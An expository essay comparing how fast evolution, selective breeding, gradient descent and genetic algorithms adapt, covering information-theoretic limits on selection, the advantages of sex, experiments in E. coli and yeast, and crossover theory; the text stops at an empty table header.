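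In January 2003, after about 31,000 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to eat citrate. The solution had contained citrate from the beginning, to help the bacteria absorb iron, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. The new ability let the population grow to about four times its previous density. None of the other 11 populations has evolved this ability.

A shortage of trials doesn't easily explain the wait. *E. coli* mutates at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per base, so in a flask that produces 500 million new cells a day, any particular single-base change should turn up every couple of months. By generation 31,000, each would have occurred about 80 times. Lenski's graduate student Zachary Blount restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages to see whether citrate use would evolve again, and it did so more readily from later samples. Blount,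 Lenski and a colleague concluded in 2008 that an earlier mutation, present by about generation 20,000, had made citrate use more likely to evolve. A larger flask would have shortened the wait for each mutation, but the bacteria would still have needed the earlier one first.

### Dividing a fixed number of evaluations

Unlike nature, breeders and engineers work within a budget. A breeder who can afford to raise only C animals in total must choose between a large herd for a few generations and a small one for many. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* works out which is better for a trait that depends on a great many genes whose effects add up. In its model, the breeder keeps the best fraction of each generation as parents, and no new mutations arise, so selection can only use the variation present at the start.

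A very small herd loses that variation to drift within a few generations, while a very large one keeps it, but the budget runs out before selection has used much of it. The best constant herd size is 1.213√C, with 27% of the animals becoming parents, which improves the trait by 0.574√C standard deviations.

With 10,000 animals in total, the breeder should raise about 121 per generation for 82 generations, for an improvement of 57 standard deviations. With a million animals, the best plan is about 1,213 per generation for 824 generations, for an improvement of 574. Raising 100 times as many animals therefore gives only about ten times the improvement, and the best plan increases both the size and the number of generations about tenfold.

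The paper also considers starting with a larger herd and shrinking it as the budget runs down, and gives an improvement of 0.883√C for the best such plan. This looks like a mistake, because that part of the calculation uses the total number of animals to work out how fast variation disappears, but drift depends only on the number of parents. Counting only the parents gives an improvement of about 0.636√C, which is 11% more than a constant herd achieves, rather than 54% more.

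The model of inheritance behind the result predicts real selection experiments well. In experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies lasting 50 generations, traits changed by only about 10–20% less than predicted. The model is less accurate for large herds, because selection fixes the best version of many genes, leaving little to improve. In the paper's simulations, which used 10,000 genes, the square-root rule held for up to about 50 parents per generation. Over thousands of generations, new mutations also become important and the rule no longer applies.

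### Batch size in gradient descent

Batch size plays much the same role in SGD as effective population size does in evolution. Drift changes a gene's frequency by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/Nₑ. Similarly, the variance of the noise in a gradient is proportional to 1/B, where B is the number of examples in the batch. Engineers can spread a batch over thousands of chips, so they would like to use large batches and take fewer steps.

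This works only up to a point. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), described the trade-off with two formulas:

steps = S_min (1 + B_c/B)

examples = E_min (1 + B/B_c).

S_min is the number of steps that training would take with perfect gradients, and E_min is the smallest number of examples that could reach the same loss. B_c, the *critical batch size*, is roughly the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

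| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |

When the batch is well below the critical size, doubling it nearly halves the number of steps, so training uses almost no extra data. Well above that size, the extra examples only make an already accurate gradient more accurate. Even a perfect gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters, which limits how much one step can achieve. The evolution strategies that Dailey and colleagues studied levelled off at about 30 copies for a similar reason.

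The formula for B_c relies on strong assumptions, so Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They continued training partly trained OLMo language models with various batch sizes and checked how large a batch could get before the loss got worse. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. The pattern was much the same in models with one billion and seven billion parameters. When they retrained the smaller model, increasing the batch size as training went on, it reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43% fewer steps.

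Large training runs use enormous batches. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens with a constant batch of 67 million tokens. That is about 231,000 steps, close to the number of human generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Both procedures therefore get diminishing returns from doing more in parallel, but for different reasons. A gradient step changes every parameter at once, and the next step starts from the result. Selection needs thousands of generations to spread a mutation with a 1% advantage, although it can spread many at the same time. Past the critical batch size, SGD gains almost nothing from more examples per step, whereas an asexual population always gains a little from more organisms, because its fittest organisms get slightly further ahead of the rest. The gain is so small that, by Desai and Fisher's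 formula, the population of a billion in the table would have to grow to about 10¹⁶ to adapt twice as fast.

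## How sexual reproduction changes the rate of adaptation

In an asexual population of ten million, with one beneficial mutation per 100,000 births and a 1% advantage from each, clonal interference slows adaptation from one beneficial mutation gained per generation to about one every 210 generations. Sexual reproduction can reduce this slowdown by combining mutations from different lineages. Most theorists agree that this can speed up adaptation, but their estimates of how fast a sexual species can adapt range from less than one bit per generation to thousands.

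### What sex costs

Suppose each pair of finches raises two surviving chicks, on average one son and one daughter. A mutant female that bred without a mate and raised just as many chicks would have two daughters, each able to do the same. Her descendants would double every generation, going from one bird in a million to half the population in about 20 generations. Biologists call this the twofold cost of sex. The cost comes from producing males, so it disappears if a couple can raise twice as many young as a lone female. Finding a mate also takes time and energy, and mating spreads disease.

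Shuffling genes can also do harm, because an animal that has survived to breed already has a combination that works. Suppose variants A and B work well together, as do a and b, but the mixtures Ab and aB work badly. If a parent with A and B mates with one carrying a and b, half of the young may get a bad mixture. In the simplest models, which assume a population at equilibrium and no mutation, migration or drift, theorists have proved that selection eliminates any gene that increases recombination.

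Shuffling genes creates useful variety when good variants mostly occur in the same genomes as bad ones, because some offspring then inherit more good variants than either parent had, but when good variants already occur together, shuffling splits them up and makes the offspring more alike.

Even so, nearly all animals and plants reproduce sexually at least some of the time. The biologist Robert Vrijenhoek and colleagues could list only 22 fish, 23 amphibians and 29 reptiles that don't, out of about 42,000 known vertebrate species. Most asexual species have close relatives that reproduce sexually, which suggests that lineages that stop reproducing sexually seldom last long. Faster adaptation might explain this, but its benefits build up over many generations, whereas an asexual mutant benefits immediately from not producing males.

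### Where "about one bit" comes from

Suppose half of each generation dies before breeding and the survivors all have equally many young. A variant's frequency can then at most double each generation, even if only individuals without it die. The variant needs about ten doublings, and so about ten generations, to spread from one genome in 1,000 to the whole population. Making a 1-in-1,000 outcome certain takes about ten bits of information, so selection has added about one bit per generation.

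In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many animals die because they lack a slightly better variant as it spreads under slower, more realistic selection. The total is about ln(1/p) times the population size, where p is the variant's starting frequency. This total doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but for proportionally longer. If the variant starts at 1 in 1,000, the deaths come to 6.9 times the population size. If a tenth of each generation dies this way, the variant takes 69 generations to spread, and selection gains 0.14 bits per generation.

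In 1961, Motoo Kimura converted Haldane's count of the deaths selection requires into bits, and estimated that the lineage leading to higher mammals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. Worden's 1995 limit has the same form and is meant to cover sexual species too. Wei Dai objected that Worden's proof left out the exchange of pieces between chromosomes, for which Worden gave only a plausibility argument.

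The doubling argument applies to whole genomes only if children copy them. Suppose 20 good variants each have a frequency of 10% and occur independently. Only one bird in 10²⁰ would carry all 20, so a real population has no such bird whose descendants could double. In a sexual population, all 20 variants can become more common at the same time, and a bird that carries them all will eventually hatch.

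### MacKay's model

In MacKay's model, each animal has G genes, each either correct or incorrect. An animal's fitness is the number of correct genes it has. Every couple has four children, and the fittest half of all the children survive to breed.

Suppose half of the gene copies in the population are correct and mating has shuffled them thoroughly. Each child's genome is then like G coin tosses. The average number of correct genes is G/2, and the standard deviation is √G/2. The better half of any bell-shaped distribution lies, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. One round of selection therefore gains

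0.8 × √G/2 ≈ 0.4√G correct genes.

For a million genes, the number of correct genes per child has a standard deviation of 500, so the survivors have about 400 more correct genes than the average child. They mate, the shuffling spreads their children out again, and the next generation gains about another 400. As the fraction of correct genes, f, rises, the spread and the gain per generation shrink in proportion to √(f(1 − f)). With these gains, the population goes from half correct to essentially all correct in about 1,970 generations.

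This is slightly too fast because it assumes that each child draws its genes from the whole population. Real children have two parents, and survivors are more alike than the generation they came from, so a single round of mating doesn't restore the full spread. MacKay allowed for this and calculated a gain per generation of

√(2/(π + 2)) × √(f(1 − f)G) ≈ 0.62√(f(1 − f)G).

For a million genes, this gives 312 correct genes in the first generation instead of 400, and 2,520 generations instead of 1,970.

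Without recombination, children differ from their parents only through new mutations. Suppose three quarters of the genes are correct and each child has one mutation on average. Most mutations then break a correct gene, so the average child has half a correct gene fewer than its parent. Selection adds about one correct gene, which leaves a net gain of half a gene per generation. More mutation doesn't help, because with four mutations per child, selection adds two correct genes and mutation removes a net two. Even with the best mutation rate at every stage, the asexual population would need about a million generations, roughly 400 times as many as the sexual one.

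The model starts with both versions of every gene already common, which makes adaptation easy for the sexual population. The population must also be large, because with a million genes, selection on each one is so weak at first that it would take several thousand animals to avoid losing many correct versions through drift.

### Correct genes and bits

After the first round of selection, the correct version of each gene has risen from 50% to about 50.04% of the copies. Someone who sequenced one of the animals and guessed from it which versions were correct would do hardly better than by tossing coins, so gaining 400 correct genes is not the same as gaining 400 bits.

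Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, uses a formula that takes this into account. If a fraction p of the copies are correct, gene frequencies hold

G(1 − h(p)) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When p is close to a half, this is approximately 2.9G(p − ½)². It gives the following figures for the simple version of MacKay's model with a million genes.

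| Generation | Correct genes per animal | Bits gained so far | Bits gained in this generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,400 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 504,000 | 46 | 9 |
| 100 | 539,900 | 4,600 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 857,900 | 410,000 | 720 |

The first generation gains less than one bit, as Yudkowsky and Worden would expect. The rate then climbs because the information depends on the square of the distance between the share of correct genes and 50%. It peaks at about 760 bits per generation, when 92% of the genes are correct, and averages about 500 over the whole process. MacKay's square-root law therefore holds for correct genes from the start, but for bits it holds only after selection has shifted the gene frequencies a long way.

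### Additive fitness and a simulation that broke the rule

Survival in MacKay's model depends only on fitness rank, which weakens Worden's objection that fitness isn't additive because a chain of enzymes needs every one of its members. If each faulty enzyme cuts the chain's output by 5%, the effects multiply instead of adding, but animals with fewer faults still rank higher, so selection gains just as many correct genes. A fault that stops the chain may kill the animal, and such faults don't become common.

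The model fails more seriously when the best version of one gene depends on another gene. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) modifies the model to include this dependence. In its simplest case, genes come in pairs, and a pair works if both genes are 0 or both are 1. Suppose the two versions of each gene are equally common. Selection increases the share of working pairs, but it favours 00 and 11 equally, so the two versions stay equally common. The next round of mating splits the pairs up, and the share of working pairs falls back to exactly half, which erases the entire gain from selection.

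The problem is temporary. If drift makes 0 slightly more common than 1 at both positions, their equations imply that selection increases the imbalance by a fraction of about 1.1/√G per generation at first, or about 0.1% with a million genes. The population eventually settles on one version, after which mating no longer breaks the pairs. So interactions can cancel the benefit of sex for a long time, but Worden's conclusion that MacKay's result is irrelevant to any real organism seems too strong.

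The dispute over Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte estimate concerned a different limit, the amount of information that selection can protect from mutation. The estimate relied on a rule that biologists summarise as "one mutation, one death", meaning that it takes about one death to remove a harmful mutation, whether severe or mild. A very harmful mutation soon kills its carrier, while a mild one spreads to many animals before it kills any.

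*On the evolution of recombination and meiosis* credits Haldane with a 1937 result about harmful mutations. If mutations act independently and each newborn has an average of μ new harmful ones, the average fitness of a very large population settles at e^(−μ) times that of a mutation-free animal. With an average of one new harmful mutation per birth, average fitness is 37% of the mutation-free level. With six, it is 0.25%, so a mutation-free couple would need about 800 surviving children for the average couple to have the two that keep the population stable. This seems to severely limit how much of a genome can affect fitness.

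In Yudkowsky's simulation, each couple had four children and the best half survived, as in MacKay's model. With a 10% mutation rate, selection maintained about 20 bits instead of the 10 he expected. Wei Dai simulated 1,000 animals with 1,000 genes at mutation rates from 3% to 14%, and found that the information maintained varied with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Another contributor made the population asexual, and it maintained 6 bits at a 10% mutation rate, 12 or 13 at 5%, and 27 at 2.5%. Halving the rate in the asexual population only roughly doubled the information, as the original argument predicted.

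Yudkowsky argues in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that one death can remove several mutations, even if removing each mutation requires a death. Suppose newborns carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The better half will average about 92 and the worse half about 108, so discarding the worse half lowers the average by eight. The population can therefore absorb eight new mutations per birth. If newborns carry 10,000 mutations, selection can lower the average by 80 per generation. Sex sustains this by shuffling genes, which restores the variation in mutation counts among the children each generation.

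The result depends on a sharp cut-off between the animals that breed and the rest. In nature, many fit animals die by accident, and survival rarely depends on an exact count of mutations. *On the evolution of recombination and meiosis* notes that neither recombination nor epistasis alone changes Haldane's result, but the two together do. A cut-off is a strong form of epistasis, because one more mutation makes no difference to an animal well inside the better half but is fatal to one at the border. MacKay's critics are therefore right to ask for realistic interactions between mutations, but some interactions make sex more advantageous.

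*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a personal essay, argues that MacKay's model may underestimate the speed of adaptation because its animals mate at random. If the fittest animals preferred one another as mates, their offspring would vary more in fitness and selection could act faster. This is plausible, although choosy animals also put more effort into finding a mate.

### A limit that allows for chance

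*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit on how fast selection can add information. The limit covers both sexual and asexual populations and doesn't assume that gene effects add up. The paper measures the information added by how much a population's possible outcomes under selection differ from those under mutation and drift alone. If selection forces n DNA bases to be exactly right, for example, it adds 2n bits. It can also add a fraction of a bit at each of many bases.

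Their limit on the information gained per generation is

kNC.

N is the population size. k is 1 for asexual species, and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally animals reproduce:

C = average of w log₂ w,

where w is an animal's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If everyone has the same expected number, C is zero. If only the better half breed, w is 2 for them and zero for the rest, so C is 1 bit. A sexual population of 1,000 with this kind of selection could gain at most 2,000 bits per generation. MacKay's model, with its peak of 760, would stay within that limit.

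The limit is N times looser than those of Kimura and Worden, which leave out genetic drift. Without drift, a variant succeeds only if selection raises its frequency all the way to 100%. In a finite population, even a neutral mutation sometimes spreads by chance, and selection can act by making a mutation more likely to spread.

Suppose a mutation occurs in one member of an asexual population of 100. The mutation would be certain to spread to the whole population only if nobody but the carrier bred, which would gain 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection that raised the mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population from 1% to 2% would gain only 0.006 bits, but very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because it mostly makes the mutation spread faster, which doesn't change whether it eventually reaches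 everyone.

Weak selection on one gene achieves very little, so adaptation can be both fast and efficient only if weak selection acts on many genes at once. Recombination makes this possible by letting the genes spread almost independently. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining genes, where each good variant gave a 1% advantage. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits at each gene, which means the good variant made up around two thirds of the copies. This came to 88 bits over the whole genome, and maintaining them took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

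The estimate for a human-sized genome assumes an effective population size of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03 bits. Under the formula for weak selection, this value of C corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20% in the expected number of offspring. The limit is 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, which would be enough to specify 10% of the human genome exactly.

Hledík and colleagues don't think this happened. Some selection was probably strong, and therefore less efficient per bit. Conditions also change, so selection reverses some of its earlier changes. Their result is an upper limit, and a real population could be far below it. But it undermines Worden's argument about the human brain. Over the same 100,000 generations, the limit would allow 7.5 megabytes of new information in the whole genome, compared with Worden's 12 kilobytes for the brain. Yudkowsky's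 observation that species don't seem to gain thousands of bits per generation still stands. Wei Dai replied that beneficial mutations may be too rare.

Watkins reached a similar conclusion about maintenance through a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. After many generations she releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. Watkins asks how long a message she can send. Because Bob gets only one fly, every fly has to carry the whole message, much as every animal has to carry the instructions for its own body.

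If the population is large, shuffling is thorough and the mutation rate per gene is u, Alice can send about 0.11/u² bits. When one gene in 1,000 mutates per generation, that is about 115,000 bits, and 250 flies are enough to send roughly half of them. The best genome for sending the message is very long, with selection only slightly favouring one version of each gene. Watkins compares it to an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many unreliable symbols.

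Without recombination, the limit is on the order of (ln N)/u, however strictly Alice selects. With 500 asexual flies, that is several thousand bits. To match the sexual flies, she would need roughly e^(1/u), or e¹⁰⁰⁰, asexual flies. Watkins's sexual model overstates what two parents can do, because it lets each child draw genes from the whole population, but simulations with two parents also showed a large advantage for sex at low mutation rates.

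### When genes get in each other's way

Bill Hill and Alan Robertson showed in 1966 that selection on one gene makes selection on nearby genes less effective. Suppose good variants of two genes are spreading in a finite population. By chance, some genomes have both and some have one good variant with one bad. Genomes with both good variants soon take over and those with neither soon disappear, but the mixed genomes linger because they are about equally fit and selection can't easily separate them. Good variants therefore tend to end up next to bad ones, and in that situation shuffling creates useful variety.

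This *Hill–Robertson interference* includes clonal interference, but it also occurs in sexual species because genes on the same chromosome are often inherited together. A pair of chromosomes typically exchanges pieces at only one or two places when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Strong selection can cause interference even when genes are shuffled freely. In another simulation by Hledík and colleagues, with 10,000 genes, interference began to reduce the information a population could maintain when the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation. Extremely strong selection left little variation for recombination to shuffle.

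Several breeding experiments provide some indirect evidence that interference matters in real animals and plants. Breeders selected for a trait unrelated to recombination, such as how readily flies climbed through a maze, and measured recombination before and afterwards. Where recombination changed significantly, it usually rose, by an average of about 25%. A gene that increases recombination can spread because it helps create successful combinations of genes and is then inherited along with them.

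Neher and colleagues worked out how much recombination a large population needs. In their model, organisms mostly reproduce asexually and mate at rate r per generation. As average fitness rises, a new mutation survives only if mating keeps moving it into fitter genomes.

Interference hardly matters if

r > 2s√(NU_b),

where s is the advantage of each mutation and U_b is the rate of beneficial mutations. For the population of ten million, with s = 1% and one beneficial mutation per 100,000 births, the threshold is 0.2. If more than a fifth of the organisms mate in each generation, the population gains about one beneficial mutation per generation, roughly 210 times as many as without sex.

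For a population of a billion, the threshold is 2, so even organisms that mated once every generation would suffer from interference. When mating is rarer than about a sixth of the threshold, population size has only a logarithmic effect on the rate of adaptation, and doubling the rate of mating makes adaptation about four times as fast.

The main version of the model shuffles all genes equally thoroughly at each mating and leaves out epistasis, so 210 is probably too high for organisms with real chromosomes.

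### Sex in yeast

Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai tested several of these ideas in 2016 with baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They kept six sexual and 12 asexual populations, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells, in the same kind of nutrient broth for around 1,000 generations. The sexual populations mated and shuffled their genes every 90 generations, for 11 rounds.

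Such experiments are difficult because nearly all the cells must mate. McDonald and colleagues gave the two mating types different genes for drug resistance and for making nutrients. By changing the drugs and nutrients, they could kill cells that hadn't mated and, later, cells that hadn't separated into new single-genome cells. Fewer than one cell in 1,000 escaped this selection.

The sexual populations adapted significantly faster than the asexual ones. Each sexual population consisted of two groups that mixed at each mating, so McDonald and colleagues also tested asexual populations made of two groups that mixed without mating. These adapted no faster than unmixed asexual populations, which means mixing alone doesn't explain the result.

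They then sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations and tracked the mutations that became common enough to detect.

| | Asexual | Sexual |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations detected | 183 | 167 |
| Mutations that took over | 143 (78%) | 27 (16%) |
| Of these, mutations that changed a protein | 88 | 22 |
| Mutations in genes that left the protein unchanged | 20 | 0 |

The sexual yeast became fitter with about a fifth as many mutations taking over the population as in the asexual yeast. In asexual populations, whole groups of mutations rose and fell together, and those that left a protein unchanged were almost as likely to succeed as those that altered one. Most spread because they shared a genome with a beneficial mutation. In the sexual populations, whether a mutation spread depended largely on its own effect on fitness.

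Some of the passenger mutations were harmful. McDonald and colleagues measured the effects of individual mutations by crossing evolved yeast with its ancestor and watching which mutations spread among the offspring. They found clearly harmful mutations that had taken over asexual populations, but none that had taken over sexual ones. One mutation that spread in a sexual population looked harmful when they put it into the ancestor, but it was beneficial in the evolved yeast, an example of epistasis.

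The experiment shows that even occasional sex helps, but it doesn't measure whether the benefits of sex outweigh its disadvantages. Yeast has no males that consume resources without producing offspring, and the asexual populations never competed with the sexual ones in the same flask. The experiment also can't test MacKay's square-root law, because each population began as a single clone and depended on new mutations for variation.

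Populations that start with a lot of variation are closer to MacKay's starting point. *Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review of yeast experiments with such populations, reports that they adapt quickly, mainly by using variants already present, and that sex makes this more efficient. In the 2017 experiment described in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, tiny aquatic animals lived in water that was salty and short of food. Sex sped up adaptation very early on by bringing together beneficial variants of different genes. Clearing out harmful mutations may matter more later, when a population is near peak fitness.

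None of these experiments comes close to showing a gain of hundreds of bits per generation. They also provide little evidence about the case Worden cares about most, in which genes interact strongly. Kosheleva and Desai note that theorists have explored some simple models of gene interaction (epistasis) but still don't understand well how sex affects the speed of adaptation when the interactions are strong.

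## Recombination as an algorithm, in genes and in software

MacKay's model, with its square-root gain, assumes that a good gene variant is good whatever other variants accompany it. Livnat and Papadimitriou studied the case in which a variant's effect depends on the others. They argue that selection achieves something different in a sexual species than in an asexual one. With Erick Chastain and Umesh Vazirani, they also showed that selection in a sexual species follows the steps of a well-known learning algorithm.

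### Multiplicative weights

Suppose you bet on football every week with advice from several tipsters. The *multiplicative weights update* tells you how far to trust each one:

xᵢ ← xᵢ(1 + εmᵢ) / (1 + εm̄).

Here xᵢ is the weight you give tipster i, mᵢ is how well that tipster's latest tip paid (between −1 and 1), m̄ is the weighted average payoff and ε is a learning rate. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains that you end up doing almost as well as the best tipster, even though you couldn't have known at the start who that was. The shortfall is called *regret*.

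In *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues derive the same formula for genes under weak selection, where every genotype's fitness lies between 1 − s and 1 + s for some small s. The tipsters are the variants of one gene, the weights are their frequencies, and ε is s. The payoff mᵢ comes from the average fitness of organisms that carry variant i. The genes are players in what game theorists call a coordination game, in which they all get the same payoff because they share a body.

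Take two genes with two variants each and the following fitnesses, so that s = 0.05.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| A2 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

A1 and B1 make the fittest pair, but suppose each has a frequency of only 10% and mating has shuffled the genes thoroughly. A1 is then paired with B2 90% of the time, so its average fitness is 0.1 × 1.05 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.996. A2 averages 1.026 and the whole population 1.023. A1 therefore falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.996/1.023, or 9.74%, in the next generation. B1 falls by the same amount, and A2 and B2 eventually take over.

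Without sex, the 1% of organisms that carry both A1 and B1 would pass on the pair intact. They would outnumber the A2B2 organisms after about 230 generations and then take over. The sexual population reaches the best pair only if A1 and B1 are common enough at the start. If they are equally common, each must start above 40% in this example.

### Mixability

Livnat and Papadimitriou call a variant's average fitness across many genetic partners its *mixability*. A variant with a fitness of 1.05 with one partner and 0.97 with nine others averages 0.978 if all ten are equally common, so it will lose to a variant with a fitness of 1.01 with all of them. According to Chastain and colleagues, asexual selection finds the largest entry in the fitness table, while sexual selection finds the rows and columns with the best averages.

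On this view, sex tests each variant by breaking up successful combinations, and *Sex as an Algorithm* compares the process to a randomised algorithm. If a new variant interacts with n other genes, then after about log n generations of shuffling its carriers are a fair sample of the combinations it could occur in. An asexual lineage would get such a sample only if the same mutation arose separately in many individuals.

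Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, simulated this with 2,000 organisms and 12 genes. They gave each of the 4,096 possible genotypes a random fitness, then adjusted these values so that one variant of the first gene was 11% better than the other on average. The population began as two clones with opposite variants of every gene. After one generation, selection had favoured the better variant in 99% of runs with sex and 64% without it. With a 1.1% difference, the figures were 60% and 52%.

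The asexual population was at a disadvantage here because selection could act on only one genome carrying each variant. Starting with many different clones would have helped. The simulation also builds in a large difference between the variants' average fitnesses. If fitnesses were purely random, the two averages, each taken over 2,048 genotypes, would usually be within 1% of each other. Vasylenko and colleagues accept that for the effect to matter in nature, interactions between genes must be common but not too complicated.

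Mixability has had one clear success in engineering, where it helped to inspire *dropout*, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012. At each training step, the program switches off a random half of a network's units, so that no unit can depend on particular other units. Although dropout borrows an idea about sex, the network still learns by gradient descent.

### How much the equivalence explains

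The biologists Nick Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão objected in 2014 that asexual selection is also a multiplicative weights update, acting on whole genomes instead of single genes. *Making the most of potential* states that one version of the algorithm is exactly the replicator equation, the standard description of selection among competing types. Livnat and Papadimitriou replied that the sexual version is "far more sophisticated and organic", because each gene adjusts its own variants in a setting that the other genes create. They may be right, but they concede that the update rule doesn't distinguish sexual from asexual selection.

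Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, found a gap in the original proof. It assumes that the genes stay independent, but selection makes them correlated. In the example above, after one generation of selection and mating, A1B1 is about 4% more common than independence would predict. Meir and Parkes repaired the proof by letting each variant's payoff depend on the partners it actually has. The result then holds exactly for selection of any strength and any amount of recombination, if selection comes before mating. It holds even without recombination, which supports Barton's objection.

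Their other criticism is about the word "regret". Low regret means only that no gene could have done much better by itself, which doesn't guarantee a good result. Once A2 and B2 have taken over, A1 would score 0.99 instead of 1.03 and B1 would do no better, so neither gene has any regret. But the population is stuck at 1.03 when 1.05 was available. Meir and Parkes conclude that the outcome can be as bad as the worst local peak. When they simulated 1,000 random fitness tables with eight variants of one gene and five of the other, most runs missed the best combination. They note that Chastain and his co-authors disagree with their conclusions.

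Chastain's *The Multiplicative Weight Updates Method for Evolutionary Biology* (2017) later extended the result to strong selection and to species with two copies of each gene. In his more modest interpretation, the guarantee is that the population's average fitness, added up over time, stays close to that of its most mixable variants.

Chastain and his co-authors also hoped to explain why species keep so much genetic variety. In *Sex as an Algorithm*, each gene's new frequencies maximise

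Σ xᵢMᵢ + H(x)/s,

where Mᵢ is the sum of variant i's payoffs over all past generations and H is the entropy, a measure of diversity. Because s is small, diversity gets a large weight. But that weight is fixed, while any steady difference between the Mᵢ grows every generation and eventually outweighs it. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) proves that in models of this kind, nearly every starting point leads to a single surviving variant of each gene. Mixed equilibria do exist, as Chastain and colleagues had proved. The example has one with A1 and B1 both at 40%, but the slightest disturbance sends the population to one peak or the other.

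In *Game changing mutation*, Edhan and Hellman (2025) conclude that an infinite asexual population without new mutations reaches the fittest genotype available, while a sexual one climbs only to a local fitness peak.

Real populations are finite, though, which changes the comparison. A hundred genes with two variants each allow about 10³⁰ genotypes, so the best genotype in an asexual population is only the best of a tiny sample. *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022) summarises an argument from *Sex with no regrets* (2017) that an asexual population draws this sample once, while a sexual one keeps drawing new samples. The 2017 paper says that both kinds of reproduction carry out similar no-regret algorithms, but that sex searches more efficiently.

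This seems to be the strongest form of the claim that sex is a distinct algorithm, and it depends far more on repeated sampling than on multiplicative weights. Even mixability, the quantity that selection favours, is not entirely new. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* points out that it corresponds closely to what geneticists have long called average effects.

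### Building blocks and the royal road

John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms in the 1970s, had a different account of why crossover should help. He considered partial patterns, or *schemata*, such as "switches 1 to 8 are all on". His schema theorem says that from one generation to the next, the expected frequency of a pattern changes by a factor of at least

(W_H / W̄)(1 − π),

where W_H is the average fitness of the pattern's carriers, W̄ is the population's average, and π is the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the pattern up. If carriers are 10% fitter and the pattern breaks 5% of the time, it spreads by at least 4.5% per generation. Short, useful patterns should therefore multiply, and crossover should assemble them into larger ones. Holland called them building blocks.

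The theorem is correct, but it covers only one generation and doesn't show that the assembly works. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a problem that should have been ideal for such assembly in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*. In the standard version, 64 switches form eight blocks of eight, and a block scores only when all its switches are right. The rival method was a hill-climber that flips one random switch at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls.

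Over 200 runs, the hill-climber needed about 6,200 evaluations on average, and the genetic algorithm about 61,000. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* identifies *hitchhiking* as a serious bottleneck. When one string completed a block, its descendants soon filled the population, carrying its wrong switches in the other blocks with them. Passenger mutations spread through McDonald's asexual yeast in the same way. Although the genetic algorithm had crossover, selection removed variety faster than crossover could use it.

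In *When will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1993) then worked out how fast an ideal genetic algorithm would be. It tries random strings, saves the first example of each complete block, and combines them all instantly. Each string has a 1 in 256 chance of containing a particular complete block, so finding all eight takes about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations. That is about nine times faster than the hill-climber, which can work on only one block per flip. But the ideal algorithm has to know the blocks in advance, so it can't be used in practice and only sets a limit on what crossover could achieve.

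Crossover has a disappointing record in practice partly because many problems have no natural equivalent of genes. If you splice half of one delivery route onto half of another, the result will usually visit some towns twice and miss others.

### Problems on which crossover provably wins

Theorists have since found problems on which crossover certainly helps. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener studied a panel of n switches whose score rises as usual until only k switches are wrong, then drops, and recovers only when all n are right. With 1,000 switches and k = 3, a mutation has to flip the three wrong switches and no others, which takes about 2.7 billion tries.

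Two parents that each have three wrong switches, with none in common, differ in six places. A child that takes each switch from a random parent has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. Such different parents are hard to get because selection tends to fill the population with near-copies. Duc-Cuong Dang and colleagues proved that an ordinary genetic algorithm produces enough variety by itself to gain an advantage from recombination, although a much smaller one than the 1 in 64 chance suggests.

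Crossover helps even on the plain panel, which has no valley. Dirk Sudholt proved that a simple genetic algorithm needs about half as many evaluations there as the best method that uses only standard mutation. Benjamin Doerr, Carola Doerr and Franziska Ebel designed a genetic algorithm that needs fewer still. It makes several heavily mutated copies of a pattern, picks the best, and crosses it with the original, which keeps some of the good changes and undoes some of the bad ones.

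| Problem with n switches | Mutation only | With crossover |
|---|---|---|
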